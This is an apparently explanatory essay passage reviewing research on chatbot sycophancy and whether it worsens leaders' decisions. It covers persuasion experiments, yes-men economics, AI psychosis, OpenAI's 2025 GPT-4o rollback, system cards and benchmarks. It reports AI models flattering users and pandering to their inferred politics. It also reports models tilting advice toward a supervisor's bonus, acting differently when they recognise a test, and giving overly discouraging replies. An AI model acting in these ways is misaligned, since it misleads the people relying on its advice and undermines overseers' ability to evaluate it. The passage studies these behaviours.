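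Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions in which most of the researchers they surveyed expected flattery to do harm. They described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked for predictions. Most (85%) correctly expected the default model to be sycophantic, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices further towards the initial leaning. Only 10% expected a movement the other way as large as the one the experiment found. Only six predicted both that the default model would moderate choices and that sycophancy in itself would work against that moderation.

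The headline figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect in other settings. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so participants could change their answer only by switching to the other option, and even random switching would look like moderation. When the researchers instead used participants' certainty about those choices, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

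The results fit other explanations less well. Accuracy improved, which would not have happened if the chat had only added random noise. The more flattering version moderated people less, but it would have moderated them more if they had been recoiling from flattery. Tasks on which people spent longer did not show larger effects, which counts against the idea that they simply needed time to think. The researchers also found that they had worded the leanings in a task about carbon offsets the wrong way round, and leaving that task out made the overall effect slightly larger.

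The default model moved choices away from initial leanings in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the movement was statistically distinguishable from zero in only ten, even by a lenient standard. In the one notable exception, a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, the chat pushed the two sides further apart, though the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance. If it is real, it fits this view well, because a chatbot cannot know how much somebody enjoys coffee and so can do little except agree.

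Moral decisions are a more serious gap in the evidence. In tasks such as sharing money or paying to cure a disease, the moderating effect was only 0.07 standard deviations and could be zero. The difference from the other tasks could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that moral choices differ. But it gives little assurance about decisions in which the leader must weigh harm to other people.

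The two underlying models also responded differently to the instruction to build up the user's confidence. GPT-4o still moved people slightly away from their leanings, while GPT-5.2 did not. By default, GPT-5.2 moderated choices at least as much as GPT-4o. A more capable model may therefore be better both at advising and at flattering on request, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

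To see whether their default model was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default model, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic version. Among models released since 2024, newer ones were slightly more sycophantic, but this trend could be due to chance. At that rate, a typical model would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. The comparison covers only first replies to short, fairly neutral messages, so it can't show how the models behave after an hour of leading questions.

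Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones, but this study compared two agreeable versions.

### The political centre

John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026) made a similar argument about public opinion. Burn-Murdoch found that the major chatbots nudge people from the most extreme positions towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. A committed conservative or a user on the far left would therefore hear something more moderate from any of them.

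According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss them several times with users who were all simulated by a language model. Half of these users had political beliefs based on those of real Americans, and the other half had no political background. Burn-Murdoch matched users with chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

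James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objected mainly to the next step. To estimate where a user would end up, Burn-Murdoch averaged the user's original position and the chatbot's answer, giving the user's position a weight of 80% and the chatbot's a weight of 20%:

$$\text{new position} = 0.8 \times \text{old position} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's position}$$

On a scale where 50 is the centre, a user at 90 who hears an answer at 60 moves to 84. If the chatbot is more sycophantic and answers at 80, the user moves to 88, still towards the centre. If it repeats the user's own view, the user stays at 90. Only an answer beyond 90 could make the user more extreme. The formula therefore assumes that hearing one's own opinion repeated never strengthens it, which people worried about sycophancy dispute. It also doesn't take confidence into account.

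Rosen-Birch adds that the 20% weight has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science*, but that study tested chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, and it did not find that users generally move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from one of the universities involved, reports that arguments packed with information were the most convincing and that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. People can therefore be swayed by information without becoming well informed.

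Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch, less fairly, of ignoring sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbot was still a moderating influence on hardliners on both sides when it had information about their political leanings. The analysis is reasonable evidence of where chatbots' answers fall on the political spectrum, even under conditions that could encourage flattery, but much weaker evidence of how those answers affect people.

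*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues that the scale's survey questions exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the "far left" position is roughly Barack Obama's. It also points out that the chatbots left opinion divided into two camps and that some fringe opinions turn out to be right. The last point also applies to business. If a chief executive has spotted something conventional opinion has missed, a nudge towards that opinion will make her decision worse.

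The second part of Burn-Murdoch's argument may apply to leaders better than the numbers do. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces some of the argument's vocabulary to the philosopher Dan Williams, who holds that chatbots can deliver expert opinion without the condescension people resent in human experts. A chief executive may find it easier to accept a correction from software in private than from her finance director in front of the board. Language Log also sets Burn-Murdoch's article beside reports of "AI psychosis". Both could be accurate, because chatbots can move users towards the centre on average while a few users move far away from it.

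### Evidence against conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories test whether facts from a chatbot can sway people who are already convinced. In the latest, *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated their well-known 2024 experiment and varied it to find out why it works. The two new studies included 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue against it, and rated their confidence again.

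In the first study, which used GPT-4, average belief in the standard version fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while belief changed by only 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Of those in the second study who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it after arguing with the chatbot. In the 2024 experiment, the effect was still present two months later.

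The researchers then removed one feature of the conversation at a time. They warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the chatbot to inform instead of persuade or to keep its answers short. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, though the study could have missed a drop smaller than about half. When they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Belief tended to fall more in conversations with more evidence and better sources, and the size of the fall had no clear relation to rapport.

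This is the best support for the idea that what a chatbot tells people matters more than how warmly it tells them. It is also relevant to closed circles, because belief fell even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the theory. Their belief fell by about 7 points more than the comparison group's. That effect was smaller than the 13 points for participants as a whole, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between social support for a belief and the size of the effect.

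Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for one candidate and raised support by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the candidate than on supporters, and more effect when they gave specific evidence. That fits the idea that people have more to learn from the side they don't favour.

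But in all these experiments, researchers had told the chatbot which side to argue. The results show that facts from a chatbot can overcome a firm belief, but not that a chatbot would volunteer those facts to a user who wanted agreement. Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults, in which chatbots argued for or against theories that participants were unsure about. A chatbot's persuasive arguments help a leader only if they are sound and the chatbot does not choose them to please her.

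### What leaders would need

For leaders to benefit in the same way, the model must give them information they don't already have. That was easy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, because participants had first seen each decision only minutes before. Those who initially misunderstood the instructions moved about twice as far from their leanings as those who had not. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the chatbot helps by filling gaps in people's knowledge.

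A chief executive who has studied a competitor for a year has fewer such gaps in her knowledge. The chatbot may still have more information than she does about how similar deals turned out or what regulators have blocked. It will have little about the competitor's unpublished accounts unless she describes them, and she decides what to describe. If she doesn't mention that two large customers are about to leave, the chatbot can't raise it. By contrast, participants in the experiment mostly sent a fair description of the task, written by the researchers.

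The conspiracy experiments had a similar advantage, since a model can draw on decades of published evidence about the moon landings. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about events still in progress, for which there is less evidence. That is closer to a leader's position, although the model would have no published rebuttal of her plan to draw on.

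Leaders also have to read past the agreement and give the objections their proper weight. Participants did this with the default model, but they had formed their leanings only a minute earlier and had told no colleague, so they had no reason to defend them. An executive who has argued for a purchase all year might read the same eight points and remember the five that support her. Knowing about flattery may not help much, since participants who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI moved about as far from their leanings as those who did not. People who used AI at least weekly moved further than people who used it less, which is mildly encouraging for executives who consult it every day.

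The experiment also allowed only one short conversation per decision. Participants had six or seven chats each and did not drift towards more extreme choices, but every chat covered a new subject, so nobody carried a conclusion from one chat into the next. By contrast, a chief executive who moves on from asking whether to buy to asking how high to bid has stopped asking for the arguments against buying.

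Even if she takes those points seriously, her colleagues may never hear them. She could lower her estimate of the deal after reading the three objections, then present only the five arguments in favour because she is there to propose a purchase. Her view would be more moderate than it was the night before, but her colleagues would hear a stronger case for buying.

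## The view that the leader and the human circle matter more than the machine

The chief executive's five colleagues leaned towards buying the competitor before she opened a chatbot, and they would probably have praised her plan without one. On this view, the chatbot adds one more agreeable voice to the five she already had. It may even be franker than her colleagues, because it doesn't depend on her for a salary. If her judgement is poor, the cause is the people around her or her own character.

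### Why subordinates repeat the boss's opinion

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a boss has no objective way to judge employees' work, they can have good reason to echo the boss, even one who sincerely wants the truth. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the steps of the argument in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias.

Suppose the chief executive asks an analyst what the competitor is worth. She can't see how hard he works, and nobody will know the true value for years. She can judge his answer only against her own rough estimate, so she rewards him for coming close to it. This works as long as he doesn't know her estimate. Hers is probably somewhere near the true value, so careful work that brings his estimate closer to the true value also brings it closer to hers.

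If he learns her figure, he can simply report it, and any research he does is wasted effort. Even a hint does most of the damage. For illustration, say his research points to $60 million and is typically off by $10 million, while her own estimate is typically off by $20 million. He hears that she has about $100 million in mind, and such rumours are typically off by $10 million. To land as close as possible to her figure, he should give the rumour this much weight:

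$$w = \frac{10^2 + 20^2}{10^2 + 20^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.83$$

He gives his own research the remaining 0.17, so he reports about $93 million. A boss who understands his incentives will discount the report, but she doesn't know exactly what he heard. If she tried to work back to his honest figure, her answer would typically be off by about $50 million, which is worse than her own guess.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its employees honest. In the model, conformity also makes decision-making more centralised. This is plausible, since a leader who mostly hears her own opinion from subordinates has little reason to delegate.

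Hanson objects that the model is wrong about one aspect of real yes-men, because most of their bosses reveal their own opinions before the reports are in. A boss who wanted honest estimates would wait until afterwards. Hanson suggests that these bosses want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, the leader has already arranged for people to agree with her, and a flattering chatbot adds little.

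Leaders often face the conditions that produce yes-men. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees competing for promotion and find that yes-men appear when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. A decision to start a war or release an AI model can easily meet both conditions.

Yes-men may be a bigger problem for rulers than for other leaders. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that companies run by yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face much weaker pressure of this kind or none. A ruler's information also passes through many layers of officials, each with a superior to please. If each of four layers passes on bad news 80% of the time, only 41% of it reaches the top. These numbers are illustrative, and Block argues from economic theory, not from measurements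 of what rulers hear. A chatbot is outside this chain, so it could in principle tell a ruler what officials leave out, but it won't have information they never wrote down.

### How much of this applies to a chatbot

A chatbot cannot win a promotion, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that an AI system has no self-interest in the conventional sense and that no recognised hierarchy governs its exchanges with a user. But human raters tended to reward agreement during its training, much as the analyst's pay did. An executive also usually types her opinion into the prompt, so the chatbot doesn't have to rely on a rumour as the analyst did.

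Unlike the analyst, the chatbot was rewarded during training, by other people, so it gains nothing by agreeing with this executive. She can start a new chat and ask about the deal without saying which way she leans, or ask as though she opposed it, whereas an analyst who already knows her view can't forget it. Leaders could get more honest advice from a chatbot than from their staff, but only if they hide their opinion from it.

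Prendergast's remedy of dropping the incentive may not work as well on models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and companies that train on feedback from their own users may get different results. Still, training on approval looks like an incomplete explanation of why chatbots agree with users.

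A company can also tell a model whom it reports to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. They told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and instructed it to be objective. The information available to the model showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was already on course to reach the target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus.

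Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at stake, compared with 4.3 points more for models reporting to the auditor. This difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up experiment also found a larger increase when the bonus belonged to the model's own supervisor (12.2 points) than when it belonged to another executive (4.2 points). The bonus had no detectable effect on a decision that could not change operating income.

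Having no career therefore doesn't guarantee impartial advice. But the effect was modest, three of the eight models did not show it, and most of the models were older. When So and Imas retested models and told them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice, the effect fell by about four-fifths. So and Imas also did not test people for comparison, and a finance director with a mortgage might have been swayed much more.

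Whether a chatbot is franker than a person depends on the person. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, and others with a stranger from the same participant pool. The model affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, and the strangers in 47%. Neither the model nor the strangers often challenged people outright.

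The chatbot was clearly more agreeable than a stranger with nothing to lose. But this view depends on how the chatbot compares with a subordinate who is afraid of being fired, which that result doesn't show. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that agreeable advice can still be useful.

### What flattery does to chief executives

The best evidence that human flattery affects leaders comes from Park, Westphal and Stern's *Set up for a Fall* (2011). In January 2001 they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above $100 million. They analysed 451 of those who replied, all of whom stayed in the job at least three more years. They also surveyed managers and directors who dealt with these executives, and 3,135 answered.

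The researchers measured flattery by asking people how often they had flattered their chief executive. Over the previous year, the average respondent had exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.6 times and had agreed with a strategic opinion without fully sharing it 3.3 times. The researchers contacted about 13 such people for each chief executive who replied. If they all flattered at the average rate, a typical chief executive received insincere praise or agreement nearly twice a week.

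Each chief executive also rated their own strategic judgement and leadership against other heads of large companies, on a scale that ran up to "perhaps the best". The managers and directors rated the chief executive on the same scale, and the researchers used the gap between the two ratings to measure overconfidence. Executives who were flattered more were more overconfident. The correlation was modest (0.24), but the result held when the researchers controlled for the executives' overconfidence a year earlier.

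The overconfidence mattered most when a company was doing badly. Park and colleagues tracked how much each company changed its borrowing, its range of businesses, and its spending on areas such as research and advertising over the next two years. Among companies that lagged behind their competitors, those with more overconfident leaders changed less. The companies that changed less then performed worse, and some of their leaders lost their jobs. At struggling companies, chief executives who received one standard deviation more flattery were 64% more likely to be dismissed.

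Part of this doesn't fit the yes-man story well, because subordinates made up only a small share of the flatterers and the results were the same without them. Most of the flattery came from managers and directors at other companies, so a chief executive would still hear most of it even if she replaced every yes-man on her staff. These outsiders may have wanted a recommendation for a board seat.

Flattered executives also received about as much bad news from their colleagues as other executives did, so their overconfidence didn't depend on people hiding problems from them. They still changed less, perhaps because they blamed market conditions or poor execution by others. This casts doubt on the idea that a chatbot's objections will outweigh its praise, at least for leaders with a strategy of their own to defend.

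The study also shows how the human circle can help. Chief executives who sought advice from people who were not their friends, or who had a different professional background, changed strategy more.

This was a survey, not an experiment, so other differences between the executives could explain some of the results, although the researchers controlled for many, including narcissism. The survey measured overconfidence and reluctance to change course, but not extremity or whether the executives passed their confidence on to the rest of the leadership group.

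### Vulnerability and isolation

Another version of this view comes from clinicians who study "AI psychosis", a popular name (not a formal diagnosis) for delusions that appear or worsen during intense chatbot use. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, writes that chatbots might validate or amplify delusional content "particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis". The psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, call it a new form of a familiar illness. Patients in earlier decades believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, and some patients now have delusions that involve chatbots.

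Isolation is the other suspected cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 commentary by Keshavan and colleagues that lists socially isolated patients among those at risk, because a chatbot can replace human company.

These clinicians don't conclude that the chatbot is harmless. Carlbring and Andersson say that interactivity makes chatbots riskier than television, which couldn't respond to the viewer. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. If harm usually requires both, removing either would usually prevent it, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more.

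Prior illness also doesn't explain every case. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who developed delusions during immersive chatbot use, although the psychiatrists don't yet know how the two are linked. OpenAI figures cited in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* show that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, have signs of psychosis or mania each week. These figures don't settle the matter either, because many of those users might have been ill anyway.

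The best-known dismissal came from David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On the All-In podcast of 15 August 2025, his co-hosts wondered whether their friend Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, had been taken in by chatbots. Sacks rejected the concept of AI psychosis, asked whether it meant "people doing too much research", and compared it to "the moral panic that was created over social media, but updated for AI", according to Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder's 'AI Psychosis'*. He accepted that America had a mental health crisis but did not think AI had caused it.

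Sacks is right that the crisis is older than chatbots, and the clinicians would mostly agree, but chatbots could still have made it worse, and Gizmodo reports no evidence from Sacks that they haven't. Sacks also had a political reason to play the problem down. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that in 2026, after leaving office, Sacks told an interviewer that something "almost like a moral panic" about AI could lead America to overreact and hand the technology to China.

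The argument about psychosis applies only partly to leaders, whichever side uses it. A chief executive can become too sure of an acquisition without being ill. She can also spend all day in meetings and still be cut off from honest opinions, which is a different kind of isolation from the one that worries psychiatrists.

### What a chatbot could add to a circle of yes-men

Critics of this view reply that chatbots differ from human flatterers in important ways. The best-supported difference is that people trust chatbots more. In the charity experiment, Maier and colleagues found that participants rated the model considerably more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, even though they noticed it was more sycophantic. The more agreeable an adviser seemed, the less manipulative people thought it was. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people regarded agreeable chatbots as unbiased.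 An executive may discount praise from someone who wants a board seat but see no such motive in a chatbot.

However, trust did not change how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a stranger and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. This may be because the model, when it named an amount, suggested almost the same on average as the human advisers did.

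It is also unclear whether chief executives would give a chatbot's praise much weight. Park and colleagues found that favourable press coverage had no effect on strategy once they accounted for flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect fellow executives' opinions more than journalists'. Chief executives might see a chatbot as a peer with wide knowledge of business, or as another outsider who has never run a company.

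Another reply is that a chatbot is available at all hours. This is true, and a chatbot can also say more in less time. In the charity experiment, the model wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and its conversations were about a minute shorter. An executive could hear more agreement in one evening than her colleagues offer in a month. But there is little evidence about what effect the extra agreement has. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* says constant availability may act on existing vulnerabilities, but explicitly makes no causal claim.

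The evidence on privacy is indirect. PsyPost reports seven studies in which observers judged leaders who rewarded flattery to be naive and less competent. Leaders who care about their reputation therefore have a reason to resist flattery in public that they lack in a private chat. The studies relied partly on hypothetical scenarios and did not involve chatbots.

A chatbot also has no colleagues who might tell it privately that the plan is bad. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that a human therapist keeps hold of a shared reality outside the conversation, while a model's answers follow from what the user has typed. This overstates the difference for models that can search the web or that learned a good deal about the world in training. The argument is more accurate for a confidential acquisition, which the chatbot knows about mainly from the person who wants it.

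The claim that AI adds little also assumes that more agreement has little effect on a leader who already hears plenty of it. Park and colleagues cite research that suggests the opposite. People examine a compliment less critically when they have already heard it from others, and they overestimate how widely others share the opinion. If chatbots count as another source, their agreement would have the most effect on leaders who are already surrounded by yes-men. The survey can't show whether chatbots count in this way, because nobody in it was using one in 2001.

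## How agreeable are the models that leaders use?

The first point in dispute is how agreeable current models are, because a chatbot that doesn't flatter leaders can't add to the agreement they already get from yes-men. Developers report large reductions in sycophancy since 2025. Independent tests still find that models tend to side with the user, and that the strength of this tendency depends heavily on the user's wording. This evidence covers only the first step, the advice a leader gets from a model, and can't show what she does with it.

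### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process until an update to GPT-4o went wrong. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing the update in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised almost anything users proposed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

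The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues about users' own ratings, but it doesn't prove it because OpenAI changed several things at once.

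OpenAI's checks missed the update's sycophancy because most of them measured something else. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because users enjoy it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" in a blog post (2025). In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when users' ratings look good.

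OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. An executive who had relied on ChatGPT for months could therefore have received much more flattering advice that weekend without knowing that the model had changed.

### What the makers measure now

Anthropic publishes sycophancy results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model released in September. Another model acted as the investigator and ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, which the card defines as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than the company's earlier models.

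The audit doesn't show what share of conversations contain flattery. The judge scores every session for sycophancy, even when the scenario is unrelated, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Relative figures don't show how common flattery is either. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on a personal website, relays Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. That could be a fall from frequent to occasional flattery, or from rare to very rare.

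A model with a lower sycophancy score can also be too negative. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chief executive who gets a discouraging reply to every proposal will learn to ignore such replies, even when the deal is bad.

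Anthropic's definition of sycophancy also covers praise and agreement better than it covers the choice of facts. The September card separately measures important omissions, meaning failures to mention something the user would clearly want to know. Mythos 5.1 was broadly similar to other recent models on that measure. A chatbot that mentions only the successful acquisitions would do badly on omissions, but might do well on sycophancy if its tone were restrained. The model of Chandra and colleagues suggests that flattery through selective facts is the hardest kind for an alert user to notice, so reducing it would matter most to leaders.

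Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers can look for evidence of this in a model's internal workings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that they found strong signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, nobody can tell how far the audit's sycophancy scores apply to ordinary use.

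### Asking and telling

The way an executive words her message can change how agreeable the answer is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute measured this effect. They started with 40 yes/no questions that have no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question in ten ways that expressed a view for or against, as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. Some versions used "I believe" and others "the user believes".

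GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered every version ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a total of 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to everything else scored higher. The researchers' statistical model places each wording on a log-odds scale, where the difference between two estimates gives a ratio of odds. Questions come out at −2.93 and plain statements at −0.14. The odds that a reply exceeds any given sycophancy score are therefore about 16 times as high for a statement:

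$$e^{-0.14-(-2.93)} = e^{2.79} \approx 16$$

The same calculation for the other wordings, applied to the acquisition, gives this:

| Wording | Estimate | Odds of a more sycophantic reply, relative to a question |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the deal sound?" | −2.93 | 1 |
| "The deal is sound." | −0.14 | 16 |
| "I believe the deal is sound." | 0.72 | 38 |
| "I am convinced the deal is sound." | 0.82 | 43 |

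(The last two rows average the "I" versions with the "user" versions. The "I" versions alone were slightly worse.)

Turning a conviction into a question therefore reduces sycophancy far more than softening it into a belief, which has almost no effect. The ratios look large partly because questions drew so little sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues also express the gap between questions and other wordings as 24 percentage points, which would be 3.6 points on a 15-point scale. Yet the median score across all conditions was only 1. These figures can both be correct only if a large minority of replies scored much higher than the rest.

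Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers define sycophancy. A neutral question reveals no opinion, so the grader can find little excessive agreement. The second experiment partly answers this objection because it kept the user's opinion in view. When a model first restated the opinion as a question and then answered the question, the odds of a more sycophantic reply fell by about 62%. They fell by about 81% when a separate model restated the opinion and passed on only the question. Telling the model not to be sycophantic cut the odds by about 46%. A leader's staff could build the restating step into her assistant so she wouldn't have to remember it.

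Models in the experiment were less sycophantic about medicine and mental health than about hobbies and relationships. The researchers take this as a sign that companies guard more carefully against flattery where the stakes are higher. The experiment did not cover business or military advice, so it is unclear whether models would treat a question about a takeover bid more like one about medicine or one about hobbies.

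The advice to ask a question also needs care, because many questions already assume a decision. Asking how high to bid, for example, assumes the decision to bid. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), which studied chatbot advice on dementia care, warns nurses against prompts such as "We are planning to implement X; how should we proceed?" and suggests asking what the ethical considerations are. Adding a tag such as "right?" can also make an opinion look like a question, as in the title of *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of such tags across 106 models.

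### Users who reveal their politics

Chatbots can adapt to opinions that a user hasn't stated. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in multi-turn conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Language models played users who had various political outlooks but never named them. The chatbots inferred each user's politics and adjusted how much they agreed, which news sources they recommended and how confidently they stated the same facts.

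In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. A chatbot whose position changed at random would do so about half the time, so 60% is a modest effect and 90% is a large one. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Some conversations ended with the chatbot encouraging the user to act on those views in the real world.

This seems to contradict Burn-Murdoch, who found that chatbots moderate hardliners even when they know the user's leanings. Both results can hold, because one study compares the chatbot's answer with its normal answer and the other compares it with the user's position. Suppose a chatbot would normally answer at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, but answers at 65 when the user is at 90. It has moved 15 points towards the user, so *AI Pandering* would count this as convergence. It is still 25 points more moderate than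 the user, so Burn-Murdoch would count it as a moderating influence.

The convergence is a problem for a leadership group even when every answer is moderate. If two directors on opposite sides of a dispute consult the same chatbot, each may come away thinking the facts favour their own side. The study used simulated users, so it shows how chatbots respond to people with strong views, but not whether those people believe the answers.

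### Why the rates cannot be compared

These studies all measure sycophancy, but their results have no common unit. *SyPS* (2026) alone uses three measures. Depending on the material, it counts how often a model agrees with a statement, how often a judge model labels the tested model's advice sycophantic, or how often the tested model tells people in personal conflicts that they are not in the wrong. *SWAY* (2026) has models answer only yes or no, which makes its scores easy to calculate, but a one-word answer can't reveal bias in which facts a model presents.

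Leaderboards leave out most of this context. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* (2026) lists April 2026 results on SYCON-Bench, a test that uses multi-turn conversations.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Share of the considerations raised that support the user's leaning | 62% for the default model |
| *AI Pandering* | Share of conversations that converge towards the user's view | 60–90% |
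| Wizwand | Sycophancy rate in conversations of several turns | GPT-4o 34%, GPT-5.2 53%, Gemini 3 Flash 68% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Graders' score for single replies, from 0 to 15 | Median of 1 |
| Anthropic | Judge's score, averaged over all scenarios | Lower for Mythos 5.1 than for earlier Claude models |

A perfectly balanced adviser would score 50% in the first row but zero on a test that counts endorsements of false claims. A reader who saw only the two percentages would think they came from different advisers, and that the one with 50% was far more sycophantic.

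Tests can also rank models differently. GPT-4o looks better than GPT-5.2 on SYCON-Bench, but Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o clearly more sycophantic than GPT-5. The two comparisons use different versions of GPT-5 and different tasks, and a model that gives a balanced first reply may still give in when the user keeps pushing. The leaderboard is also a weak source because it only collects results from elsewhere. With 100 test items, each rate could be off by as much as ten points.

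Measured sycophancy depends almost as much on the grader as on the model being graded. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Sonnet 4.5 gave much higher sycophancy ratings than GPT-5 did for the same replies. The gap between the two graders (1.44 on the log-odds scale) was nearly as wide as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 as advisers (1.56). Two laboratories using different graders could therefore report very different numbers for the same chatbot.

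The most useful comparisons apply one test to many models. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey covered 54, and all of them produced more points for the user's leaning than against it. Such tests tend to appear after the models have been in use for some time, so a leader who always uses the newest model has to rely mostly on its maker's measurements.

### Rank, expertise and memory

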